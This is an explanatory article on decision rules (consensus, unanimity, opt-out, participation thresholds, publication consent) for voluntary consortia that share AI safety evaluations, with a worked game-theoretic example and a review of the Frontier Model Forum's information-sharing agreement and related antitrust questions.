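# Consensus and opt-out rules in voluntary consortia that share AI safety evaluations

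## What a voluntary evaluation consortium decides, and by which rules

A voluntary evaluation consortium is a group of independent organisations that agree to test AI systems together or share what they know about how those systems fail. Its members may be companies that develop AI models, government institutes that study them, or both, and any member may leave. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

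None of these groups can compel a member to do anything, and public pledges do not change that. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency announced that seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed a common text in support of independent evaluations and better incident reporting. Libnanews, in *International security of the AI* (2026), noted that the communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. A consortium's work therefore depends on what its members will accept and on its rules for who may stop a project, who may opt out of it, and who must agree before anyone publishes the results.

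### What members do together, and what each gives up

A joint activity is one project of a consortium. In a shared evaluation, members measure one or more models by an agreed method, for instance to see how well they find flaws in software. In joint red-teaming, members attack or misuse a system, often another member's, to find its weaknesses. In an incident data exchange, members tell each other what has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, with their systems.

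Much of the public detail on what evaluation work requires comes from contracts between one developer and an outside evaluator. These are not consortium agreements, but they involve exchanging much the same things, most obviously staff time. Apollo Research reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its side of a project inside OpenAI took six people four months. Developers contribute time too. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's statement that work with the evaluation group METR took "significant science and engineering support on our end". The post's author doubts that the simplest arrangement, in which outsiders only send queries to a model through an API (a programming interface), could require that much support.

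The deeper a test goes, the more a developer risks by giving access. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that by default it gives outside testers models intended for the public. For harder questions, it has also supplied models with fewer safeguards and let testers read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. ITPro, in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, quotes a longer list from the company's November 2026 programme: saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with staff. In a consortium of developers, the tester may be a competitor that would like to see every item on that list.

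Red-teaming puts reputation at greater risk than a shared evaluation does. A model can do well in an evaluation, but a red team succeeds when it finds a flaw, so a member that offers its system for attack should expect bad news and must trust its rivals to handle it. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating such an arrangement. Mint, in *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, relayed a report that each side would get API access to the other's commercial models and would keep none of the data. Those terms protect confidential data fairly well but do much less for reputation, since testers would still know what they found after deleting their logs.

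An incident data exchange needs little engineering and no access to models, but members must disclose their own failures, which may help a competitor, a plaintiff or a regulator. Some exchanges reduce this risk by using a clearing house, a neutral body that receives the data, removes details that identify the member and passes on the findings.

### Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes information sharing, which includes exchanges of incident data, from incident reporting. The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in which participants both give and receive information. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a government body after an event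 that meets set criteria. A law, regulation or order generally requires it, though a company can also report voluntarily.

A consortium can write rules only for the voluntary part of incident reporting. Its members may vote to exchange data on near misses, and any member may decline to contribute, but neither the vote nor the right to decline releases a member from a legal duty. In slides of the same title for a workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, the Forum said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

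The Forum also holds that voluntary channels are better suited to near misses and other early signs of trouble that fall below the threshold for a formal report. It considers these channels fragile because sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or an advantage to their competitors, and because companies will hold back if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. This is plausible and would directly affect what members share, but the Forum gives no figures for the effect. Its members are among the firms on which broad reporting duties would fall, so its advice to define those duties narrowly is also in their interest. An exchange among developers cannot replace a formal report, because an authority outside the exchange learns nothing from it.

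### Five points at which a rule applies

A joint activity passes through five decisions, and a consortium can have a different rule for each.

1. Proposing: who may put an activity forward, and in how much detail.
2. Approving: whose agreement the consortium needs before the activity becomes one of its own.
3. Joining: which members take part.
4. Supplying: what access, data or staff each participant actually hands over, and who settles disputes about it.
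5. Publishing: who may release the results, in what form and after what delay.

A member can agree at one of these points and refuse at the next. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. When the company announced its programme in November, researchers told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the access was much narrower. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

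The contract terms show that the narrowing happens after OpenAI joins, both during the work and at publication. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce, one of the four evaluators, describes the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce's staff work on its premises for six weeks, so it has joined in the sense used above. It has not settled in advance everything it will supply. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides each request. OpenAI may also request redactions at publication, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, so outsiders will be able to tell whether Transluce looked and found nothing or lacked the access to look.

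### Who must agree

Unanimity means that a decision passes only if every member votes for it. Majority voting requires more than half of the votes, or a higher share set by the rules. Consensus is harder to define. Standards bodies use the definition in *consensus* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary: general agreement, with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", after an effort to reconcile the arguments. According to a note in the entry, consensus need not imply unanimity. Nottingham quotes US and EU rules with the same qualification.

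In a consortium of half a dozen developers, every member is an important part of the concerned interests, so a decision passes by consensus if no member sustains an objection. An objection opens a discussion, and it stops the decision only if the member still holds to it when the discussion ends. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, builds this into its voting procedure. Its *Consensus Vote* requires a member that votes no on a standard to give its reasons, and the member should, if possible, name the wording or action that would satisfy it.

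A member's silence lets a decision pass under consensus, where the chair asks for objections, but blocks it under unanimity, where every member must agree. Working consortia have to choose explicitly how to treat silence. The Open Group, an industry consortium that publishes technology standards, sends its call for consensus to all eligible members and requires no quorum, according to The Open Group's *Guidance on Decision-Making*. When its members do vote, each company has one vote, and a proposal needs 75% of the votes, not counting abstentions. The Open Group's *Overcoming Challenges* also describes "unanimity minus two", under which a proposal can pass with up to two members dissenting.

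Applied to a consortium of six members, these rules give quite different results:

| Position of the six members | Unanimity | Consensus | 75% of votes cast | Unanimity minus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 2 silent | Fails | Passes | Passes (4 of 4) | Passes |
| 5 for, 1 against | Fails | Fails if the objection stands | Passes (83%) | Passes |
| 4 for, 2 against | Fails | Fails if either objection stands | Fails (67%) | Passes |
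| 1 for, 5 silent | Fails | Passes | Passes (1 of 1) | Passes |

The last row is problematic because, without a quorum, one supporter can pass a proposal that nobody else has read. An AI developer may well be silent because its lawyers are still reviewing the terms. If the consortium counts that silence as agreement, it will later find that the developer had not agreed.

### Who must agree before publication

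Publication consent is a tested or contributing member's right to approve, delay or withhold the release of results. It is separate from the vote that approved the activity, and it varies in strength.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 give it a strong right to approve publications. Outside testers may use their work in research publications, but they must first submit the text for "review and approval in writing". The excerpts also class the terms of the agreement as confidential. METR (2025) described how such a right worked in its review of the safety tests on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft, and METR did so without changing its conclusions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams again had to approve METR's post.

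Apollo Research obtained weaker consent terms for its 2026 pilot, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Before publishing something it learned from an employee, Apollo needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent proof.

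METR's single deletion suggests that OpenAI used its power lightly on that occasion, but it is weak evidence about the power in general, because an evaluator that expects a refusal may leave a passage out of the draft without readers knowing. Apollo and Transluce are both allowed to tell readers that redactions have affected their conclusions, though not to reveal the redacted material. That right provides some check on the developer's redactions, but it does not cover what evaluators choose to leave out themselves.

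Publication consent causes more difficulty in a consortium. If a joint report covers six developers and each must consent to publication, any one of them can hold up the whole report. If the other five publish without the sixth, readers can tell from the omission which developer withheld consent.

### Who takes part

Under an opt-out rule, members take part in an activity by default, but any member may decline it and stay in the consortium. Under an opt-in rule, only the members that sign up take part. Exit means leaving the consortium. The right to decline an activity matters most to members that dislike it. Without that right, they can only object and try to stop the activity for everyone, take part unwillingly, or leave.

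Opt-in and opt-out rules differ only in how they treat members that do not reply. Suppose that in a consortium of six, two members sign up for a shared evaluation, one declines and three never reply. The evaluation has two participants under opt-in and five under opt-out, although the members' wishes are the same in both cases.

The value of those three extra participants depends on the activity. In an exchange where data flow automatically from each member's systems, a silent member contributes for as long as it does nothing, so the default increases what is shared. For red-teaming, a member has to open an account for the testers, switch off some of the safeguards and answer questions. A member that has joined by silence will have done none of this, and it participates in name only until it makes a decision at the supplying stage.

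### Blocking and under-participation

One of two failures that can follow from these rules is blocking, in which one member stops an activity that would have been worthwhile for the group. For example, if five of six developers want to compare how well their models resist misuse, but the sixth expects to score badly, consensus lets the sixth stop the comparison by sustaining its objection.

A right to opt out lets a reluctant developer stay out of a project without blocking it, but the developer may still prefer that the comparison never happen, because readers will notice who is missing from the published results and draw their own conclusions. Leaving names out of the results weakens that motive, but the public would then learn how the industry performs without learning which company to worry about.

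A consortium can instead override the objector, which is the purpose of The Open Group's variant. In a group of six, two members can then be outvoted. They still hold their own models and data, though, and a voluntary body cannot make them share either.

Under-participation is the opposite problem. All the members approve an activity, but too few join for it to be useful. Opt-in makes this likely, because a member that doesn't have to take part has little reason to object and may vote yes out of courtesy. Free riding, where a member benefits from a joint activity without contributing its share, makes the problem worse. For example, a company might read everyone else's incident reports and submit none. Participation can also fall short after enough members have joined, if each supplies too little for the testers to answer their original question.

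The usual remedy is a minimum participation threshold, under which an activity goes ahead only if a stated number of members, or a stated sum of money, is committed. This spares willing members the expense of a project too small to work, but it again lets members block the activity, this time by not joining. If a shared evaluation among six developers needs five of them, any two can stop it by staying out, without objecting or giving a reason.

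## A worked example: five developers and one joint red-teaming project

Suppose five AI developers, A to E, belong to a consortium, and one of them proposes a joint red-teaming project in which each participant attacks the systems of all the others. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how each developer would choose under different rules.

Each participant learns something worth 2 units from every other participant, such as an attack that also works on its own model. Taking part has a cost too, which covers staff time, legal review and the risk of showing weaknesses to competitors. If n developers take part, a participant i with cost c_i gains

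2(n − 1) − c_i

A developer that stays out pays nothing and gains s for each participant. At first the participants share no findings with outsiders, so s = 0. Each developer takes the others' choices as given and picks the option that leaves it better off.

### One developer that would lose

In the first case the costs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

| Developer | Cost | Gain if all five take part | Gain if E opts out |
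|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 14 |

If all five join the project, each developer learns 8 units' worth from the other four. That covers the cost for everyone except E, which would lose 2. If the consortium decides by consensus and has no opt-out, E sustains its objection, and the group drops a project worth 20 in total.

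If E can opt out, it does so and no longer has a reason to object. The other four each gain 2 less because they have one fewer system to learn from, but they all still benefit overall. The project is now worth 14, which is 6 less than with E, because E weighs its cost of 10 against the 8 it would learn and ignores the 8 that the others would learn from it.

The default also matters here. Under opt-in, a developer that signs up alone has nobody to learn from, so even A would lose 1. If each developer waits for the others, nobody joins, even though four of the five would want to take part together.

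### When one departure causes the next

In the second case, the costs are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. E is as reluctant as before, and the project would still be worth 14 if all five took part. The table shows what happens when members may opt out.

| Still taking part | A (cost 1) | B (cost 3) | C (cost 5) | D (cost 7) | E (cost 10) | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −2 | E |
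| A, B, C, D | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | out | D |
| A, B, C | 3 | 1 | −1 | out | out | C |
| A, B | 1 | −1 | out | out | out | B |
| A | −1 | out | out | out | out | A |

When E leaves, everyone else's gain falls by 2. D's gain was only 1, so it now loses by staying and leaves too. Its departure takes another 2 from each of the remaining three, which pushes C's gain below zero, and so on until nobody remains. Economists call this unravelling. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) studies a similar problem, "domino exits", among organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data.

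The two cases differ in D's cost, while E's is the same. In the first case, D gains 4 with everyone present, so it would still benefit after losing 2. In the second case, it would not. A consortium that looks only at its most reluctant member would therefore expect the opt-out to work equally well in both cases, but it saves most of the project's value in the first and none in the second.

### When outsiders can read the results

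The third case uses the same costs as the first (1, 2, 3, 4 and 10), but the participants now publish their findings. An outsider learns 1 unit from each participant (s = 1), half of what it would learn by taking part. The table shows the choice facing the most reluctant remaining developer at each step.

| Still taking part | Developer deciding | Gain if it stays | Gain if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
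| A, B, C, D, E | E | 8 − 10 = −2 | 4 |
| A, B, C, D | D | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 |
| A, B, C | C | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 |
| A, B | B | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 |
| A | A | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

D gains 2 from taking part in the project and would have stayed if the results were private. Once they are public, D can expect to gain 3 by leaving and reading the findings of A, B and C without contributing. But after D leaves, C and B have the same reason to leave, and A will not work alone, so there are no findings to read and D gains 0.

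The collapse depends on each developer treating the others' participation as fixed. That is reasonable if all five must decide by the same deadline, but less so if they decide one after another, each seeing the earlier decisions. Even then, foreseeing the collapse would not give D a reason to stay, because D loses by staying whatever happens next.

### Thresholds, restricted results and payments

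A minimum participation threshold of four restores the project in the third case. If D leaves, only three participants remain and the project stops, so D now gains 2 by staying and 0 by leaving. D therefore stays, as do A, B and C. E remains outside, reads the results and gains 4, and the total is 18.

The threshold works by making D's participation decisive. Harstad (2006), in *Flexible Integration*, gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which had a 55% threshold. Russia had to ratify the treaty to get its benefits, because refusing would have voided it. Such thresholds are common. Harstad cites a count of 297 environmental treaties, only 9 of which had no threshold, and the European Space Agency uses thresholds in its optional programmes.

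E has reason to agree to a threshold even though it intends to stay out, because it gains 4 with a threshold of four and nothing without one. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which countries first set the threshold and then decide whether to sign. Countries that do not plan to sign may still support the threshold, because it holds together a coalition that benefits them.

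However, E would resist a threshold of five because it would end E's free ride. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) finds that requiring full participation would be efficient, but that a country with bargaining power over the threshold may get one low enough to let it stay out. The developers have the same problem if they set the threshold by consensus. D may also object that it bears a cost of 4 to gain 2, while E bears no cost and gains twice as much.

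Giving the results only to participants is another way to keep D in the project. It sets s back to 0 and restores the first case, with four participants and a total of 14. That is 4 less than the total under the threshold, because E learns nothing. Independent researchers and the public would also learn nothing, a loss the total does not include.

A threshold has to be hard to lower. If D leaves, A, B and C would gain 3, 2 and 1 units by lowering the threshold to three and continuing. D would then get its 3 units without contributing, so it will leave if it expects the others to lower the threshold.

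Neither remedy helps in the second case. With a threshold of four, D would lose 1 by taking part and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. With a threshold of five, E refuses for the same reason. A threshold can discourage a member from leaving only if the project benefits that member.

A side payment of slightly more than 2 can bring E in for the first two cases, where it loses 2 when all five take part. Suppose the others pay it 2.20, or 0.55 each. In the first case the five developers then gain 6.45, 5.45, 4.45, 3.45 and 0.20. In the second they gain 6.45, 4.45, 2.45, 0.45 and 0.20, so a project that had unravelled is now worth 14 to the group. The other developers could instead lend E engineers. If this cuts E's cost from 10 to below 8, E will join without a payment.

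In the third case the same payment is too small on its own. E can gain 4 by reading what the other four publish, so it would want a payment of more than 6 to join. A threshold of five removes that option, and a payment of slightly more than 2 is again enough.

| Rule | Total, case 1 | Total, case 2 | Total, case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, no opt-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opt-out | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Opt-out with a threshold of four | 14 | 0 | 18 |
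| Opt-out, results for participants only | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Payment to E and a threshold of five | 20 | 14 | 20 |

### What it costs to need everyone's agreement

The bottom row of the table assumes that the developers can agree on a price. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, explains why this may be difficult. It treats the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off between two costs. External costs, which a member expects to suffer from decisions it did not support, fall as more members must agree and reach zero under unanimity. Decision-making costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement, rise as more members must agree, very steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

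The steep rise comes from hold-outs. If a proposal needs three votes out of five, its supporters can replace a member that asks too much for its vote with another. If it needs all five, no member can be replaced, so each can try to claim the whole benefit of the agreement in exchange for its consent.

In the first case, E needs just over 2 units to join. Without an opt-out, E's objection stops the project, and A, B, C and D lose the 22 units they would together gain if all five took part. They would be better off paying E anything up to 22. With an opt-out, they can gain 14 without E, so its participation is worth only 8 more to them and E can bargain for much less. In the second case, the opt-out doesn't weaken E's position, because the project collapses if E leaves. E can ask for almost 16 under either rule.

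Bargaining also gives members a reason to hide what they want. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, points out that each party to a deal conceals its true preferences in the hope of a larger share, and that this effort adds nothing to the total to be shared. Researchers have measured the resulting delays in Internet standards committees, which work by consensus.

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a rational person would always choose unanimity if bargaining took no time or effort, because any project that creates more value than it destroys could then win everyone's consent through compensation. For example, if a factory's smoke does real damage to the neighbours' property, the neighbours can pay for a filter and both sides will be better off. Buchanan and Tullock also accept that small groups may reach unanimity fairly easily, and that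 people will insist on something close to it when a decision threatens their property. Both points apply to five developers deciding who may examine their models.

Their argument for majority rule is harder to apply to a consortium. They were writing about governments, which can force a minority to comply, and they assumed for simplicity that nobody could leave the group. A consortium cannot force E to take part, so in the first case a majority vote with an opt-out gives 14, the same as consensus with an opt-out.

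### When nobody can enforce a vote

In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) build this lack of enforcement into their model and ask why so many international organisations decide by unanimity. Earlier theories assumed that members obey the result of a vote, and usually favoured some kind of majority rule instead.

The working-paper version, *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003), gives the fullest account of the mathematics. In its model, an action gives each member a benefit B only if every member takes part. Each member's cost is either low (below B) or high (above B), and only that member knows which. The members vote and then decide whether to act.

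In the simplest illustration there are two members, B is 1, and the possible costs are 0.5 and 1.2. When one member has the low cost and the other the high cost, acting gives them 0.5 and −0.2, a joint gain of 0.3. If neither knows in advance whether its cost will be low or high in future decisions, both would like a rule under which they act whenever at least one of them wants to. But once a decision arrives, the member with the high cost is better off refusing. In a single decision with no enforcement, the best they can do is act only when both vote yes. Unanimity needs no enforcement because it never requires a member to make itself worse off.

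Repeated decisions can make more demanding rules possible. A member that would lose today may still comply if refusing would cost it enough cooperation later. In the model, it complies if

C_H − B ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × U

where C_H is the high cost, U is a member's average gain per decision under the rule, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a member gives to the next decision relative to the present one.

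The same formula applies to the five developers. Suppose they run a series of projects with the costs of the first case, and each developer is equally likely to have the cost of 10 in any project. If all five take part every time, each gains 4 on average, but the one with the high cost can save 2 by refusing. If a single refusal ends all cooperation, members will comply as long as 2 ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ), which requires δ to be at least one third. If the consortium instead falls back on the opt-out rule, each developer still averages 2.8, so a refusal lowers each developer's average gain by only 1.2 per project, and δ must be at least 0.625. This milder penalty is more credible, but members must be more patient for it to deter refusals.

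Maggi and Morelli prove that, in their basic model, the best rule is either the majority rule members would have chosen with full enforcement, if they are patient enough, or unanimity, if they are not. Raising the required majority from, say, 60% to 80% does not help, because members who lose the vote are just as tempted to refuse to comply, and only unanimity ensures that no one is outvoted.

Their results favour majority rule in organisations that make decisions often, have stable members and usually agree, and unanimity where the stakes are high. A young consortium of competitors that runs a few sensitive projects a year looks much closer to the high-stakes case. Side payments allow majority rule to hold in more cases, but only up to a point, since the members that owe the money may also refuse to pay.

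The argument depends on different members losing at different times. If E has the highest cost in every project, it has no future gains to protect and, under the formula, no reason to comply. Maggi and Morelli discuss lasting differences between members only briefly. They expect that the best rule would sometimes give a veto to the members with the least to lose from a break-up, but do not prove it.

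In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) argue for majority rule combined with a veto. Under this rule, a member can vote against the project without vetoing it, much as an objection that isn't sustained doesn't block a project under consensus.

### Minimum and mandatory participation

Harstad's paper is about the European Union, where some countries may want to cooperate more closely than others. It compares flexible cooperation, which each member may join or decline, with rigid cooperation, in which a majority vote commits everyone or no one. Flexible cooperation is better when members differ greatly and each one's participation helps the others only a little.

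When outsiders gain nothing, flexible cooperation is better only if h is greater than 4e, where h is the difference between the project's value to the keenest member and its value to the most reluctant, and e is what a member gains from everyone else's participation. In the first case h is 9 and e is 8, so h is far below the required 32 and all-or-nothing participation should be better. The totals are consistent with this, at 20 for all-or-nothing participation and 14 for flexible cooperation. However, the example only loosely matches Harstad's model, which assumes a very large number of members with evenly spread costs and averages over good and bad projects.

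He then shows that both systems are special cases of a rule with two thresholds for the number of willing members. Below the lower one, the minimum participation threshold, no one takes part. Between the two, only the willing take part. Above the higher one, every member must take part. Any rule that treats members alike, and in which an extra yes vote never reduces participation, has this form.

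The same two quantities determine both thresholds. As the benefit to others grows, the minimum threshold should rise, to discourage free riding, and the mandatory threshold should fall, so that fewer votes can bring in the rest. As members differ more, the minimum threshold should fall and the mandatory threshold should rise. If e is a quarter of h, for example, the mandatory threshold under Harstad's equation is 62.5% of the members. He also warns against setting these rules after members know their own costs, because a majority will then choose rigid cooperation too often.

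Maggi and Morelli arrive at the same two thresholds when they allow a project to work with only some of the members and assume that outsiders gain nothing. They add that the mandatory threshold depends on enforcement. If members are too impatient, the rule loses that threshold, leaving a "coalition of the willing" that acts if it is large enough to be worthwhile. For a consortium whose members can refuse any request, the minimum threshold is the more useful part of Harstad's rule, because the group can enforce it by not starting.

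### Reputation, rivalry and hidden costs

The example so far leaves out reputation. In the third case, suppose a developer absent from the published results loses slightly more than 1 in reputation. D would then gain less than 2 by leaving, so it would stay even without a threshold. E would stay out unless its reputational loss exceeded 6. But reputation can also keep developers away, because a participant with bad results may lose more than an absentee. That risk is part of the cost of taking part, and publication would raise it just when free riding is most tempting.

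The example also leaves out competition. It assumes that a developer's gain depends only on how much it learns itself, but a real developer may dislike a project that helps a competitor more. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rivalry between two profit-seeking AI firms that continually choose how fast to develop. When neither is ahead, both pause as long as their capabilities are not too far above what safety work can handle, and both race beyond that point. Restraint is therefore possible in the model without a government, but only within limits, and the model has two firms rather than five.

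The example's most important omission for choosing a rule is probably private information. Everyone in the example knows everyone's costs, as in Harstad's model. In practice, only D knows whether its cost is 4 or 10. If the group is known to pay reluctant members, D has a reason to claim 10 and ask for the same payment as E. If all five claimed a cost of 10, a project worth 20 would appear to lose 10, and the group would abandon it. This is partly why Harstad leaves side payments out of his model. He has argued elsewhere that they can lead to conflict and delay when members' preferences are private.

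When costs are hidden, a consortium also cannot know in advance whether an opt-out will leave it with four participants or none, because that depends on D's cost. A threshold gives some protection. Developers can sign up on condition that at least three others do, and if D's cost turns out to be 7, the project stops before anyone has paid for it.

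## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, six companies that compete to build AI models agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about flaws in their models, attempts to break into them, and dangerous things the models can do. Each company decides for itself what to disclose. The five developers' project failed when too few of them took part. All six of the Forum's members have joined this agreement, so its value depends on what they disclose.

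### Members, board and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations, and says it does not lobby. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it under an operating board of representatives from the member companies.

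The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one from each of its six member companies. Most work on policy or governance. For example, OpenAI's representative is its head of national security policy, and Anthropic's is its head of global affairs.

Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in the 2025 financial year. If all six members had paid equally in 2025, each would have paid $500,000. The annual report does not list individual fees.

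The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum calls a model "frontier" if it outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The company also needs a safety record, including published guidelines for evaluating risks, internal reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and support for outside evaluations. Finally, it must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

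The three-year minimum discourages companies from joining briefly and leaving. It applies to money, however, and the published conditions do not mention sharing information.

### What the agreement covers

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories of information, which members share only with one another:

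- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who may be responsible and what methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

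The agreement has no separate category for incidents. A company that discovered a jailbreak through an incident could report the jailbreak, but a near miss might fall under any of the three categories or none, depending on how members interpret the definitions.

Chris Meserole told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that every Forum member had joined a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The phrase suggests a document separate from the membership terms. It is unclear from the Forum's public descriptions whether a company could refuse to sign it and remain a member.

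### What members have shared, and what is not public

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

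The Forum planned to extend the exchange to companies outside its membership through a voluntary pilot, starting with other frontier developers. It also intended to set up more channels with governments as needed and to share tools too sensitive for general release.

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, had complained that there were "very few public details" about how the exchange worked. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, was writing before the update, which added some detail about content but little about procedure. The Forum has not made public:

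- the text of the agreement
- the board's voting rule, including whether one member can block a change in scope or the admission of an outside company
- how much information members have shared, in total or individually
- whether any member has refused a request or withheld something relevant
- whether the Forum acts as a clearing house.

The voting rule would matter a good deal for the pilot, since a member might want to keep a competitor out of the exchange.

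In June 2026, the news items on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page did not include the pilot, and Meserole mentioned no outside participants when testifying that month. Later news has mostly concerned three of the members. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that month that the same three companies are planning a new standards body.

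### Why competition law favours separate decisions

Because the Forum's members compete with one another, their agreements can come under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion. Section 1 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

Courts mostly apply one of two tests. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, presuming harm without considering the companies' justifications. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A safety purpose does not guarantee that an agreement will pass.

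Sharing future prices, release dates or product plans can lead companies to compete less hard, even if they never formally agree to do so. Technical data about a jailbreak carry much less of this risk. But Felstead notes that access to an unreleased model may let a competitor infer commercially sensitive facts about it. Sharing under the Forum's third category could have the same effect, since a company that warns its rivals about an unreleased model's hacking ability also tells them something about how good the model is.

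The legal risk grows when companies move from sharing a warning to deciding together what to do about it. Felstead shows this with four schemes from *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on that model, and other developers pause similar work until they have adequate safeguards.

| Scheme | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
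|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure to pause | Little, because they have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to pause after a failed test | Considerable, because a court may see an output restriction that is illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | Similar to a joint restriction, though independent and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason |
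| Legal requirement | Compliance with a law or regulation | None |

Suppose one Forum member warns the others that its new model can help someone make a pathogen. A second member tests its own model, finds the same ability and decides on its own to delay the release. If the six members instead vote to hold back every model with that ability for six months, they have agreed to restrict output, and a court may find the agreement illegal without considering the harm it was meant to prevent.

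By this reasoning, the voting rule would make little difference, because consensus, unanimity and a majority vote would all produce an agreement among competitors. An opt-out would protect a member that used it and made its own decision, but the members that stayed in would still have agreed to hold back their models.

Leaving each company free to decide reduces the risk but does not remove it. Section 1 also covers implied agreements, so if all six members delayed their models shortly after a private meeting, an enforcer could investigate whether they had an understanding. Felstead points out that courts have not treated tacit coordination alone as a violation.

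Companies can also break competition law by agreeing to limit how much safety they provide. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* gives the example of European carmakers that worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission imposed fines of about a billion dollars. A consortium that adopted common safeguards would therefore do well to make them a minimum that any member may exceed.

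Lawyers disagree about whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the companies should have emphasised joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence.

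### Felstead's proposals

Felstead doubts that most safety cooperation breaks the law. He expects that sharing incident reports and testing each other's models would usually be lawful under the rule of reason, but he worries that companies won't risk an investigation to find out. He therefore proposes two changes to legislation and two steps the agencies could take themselves.

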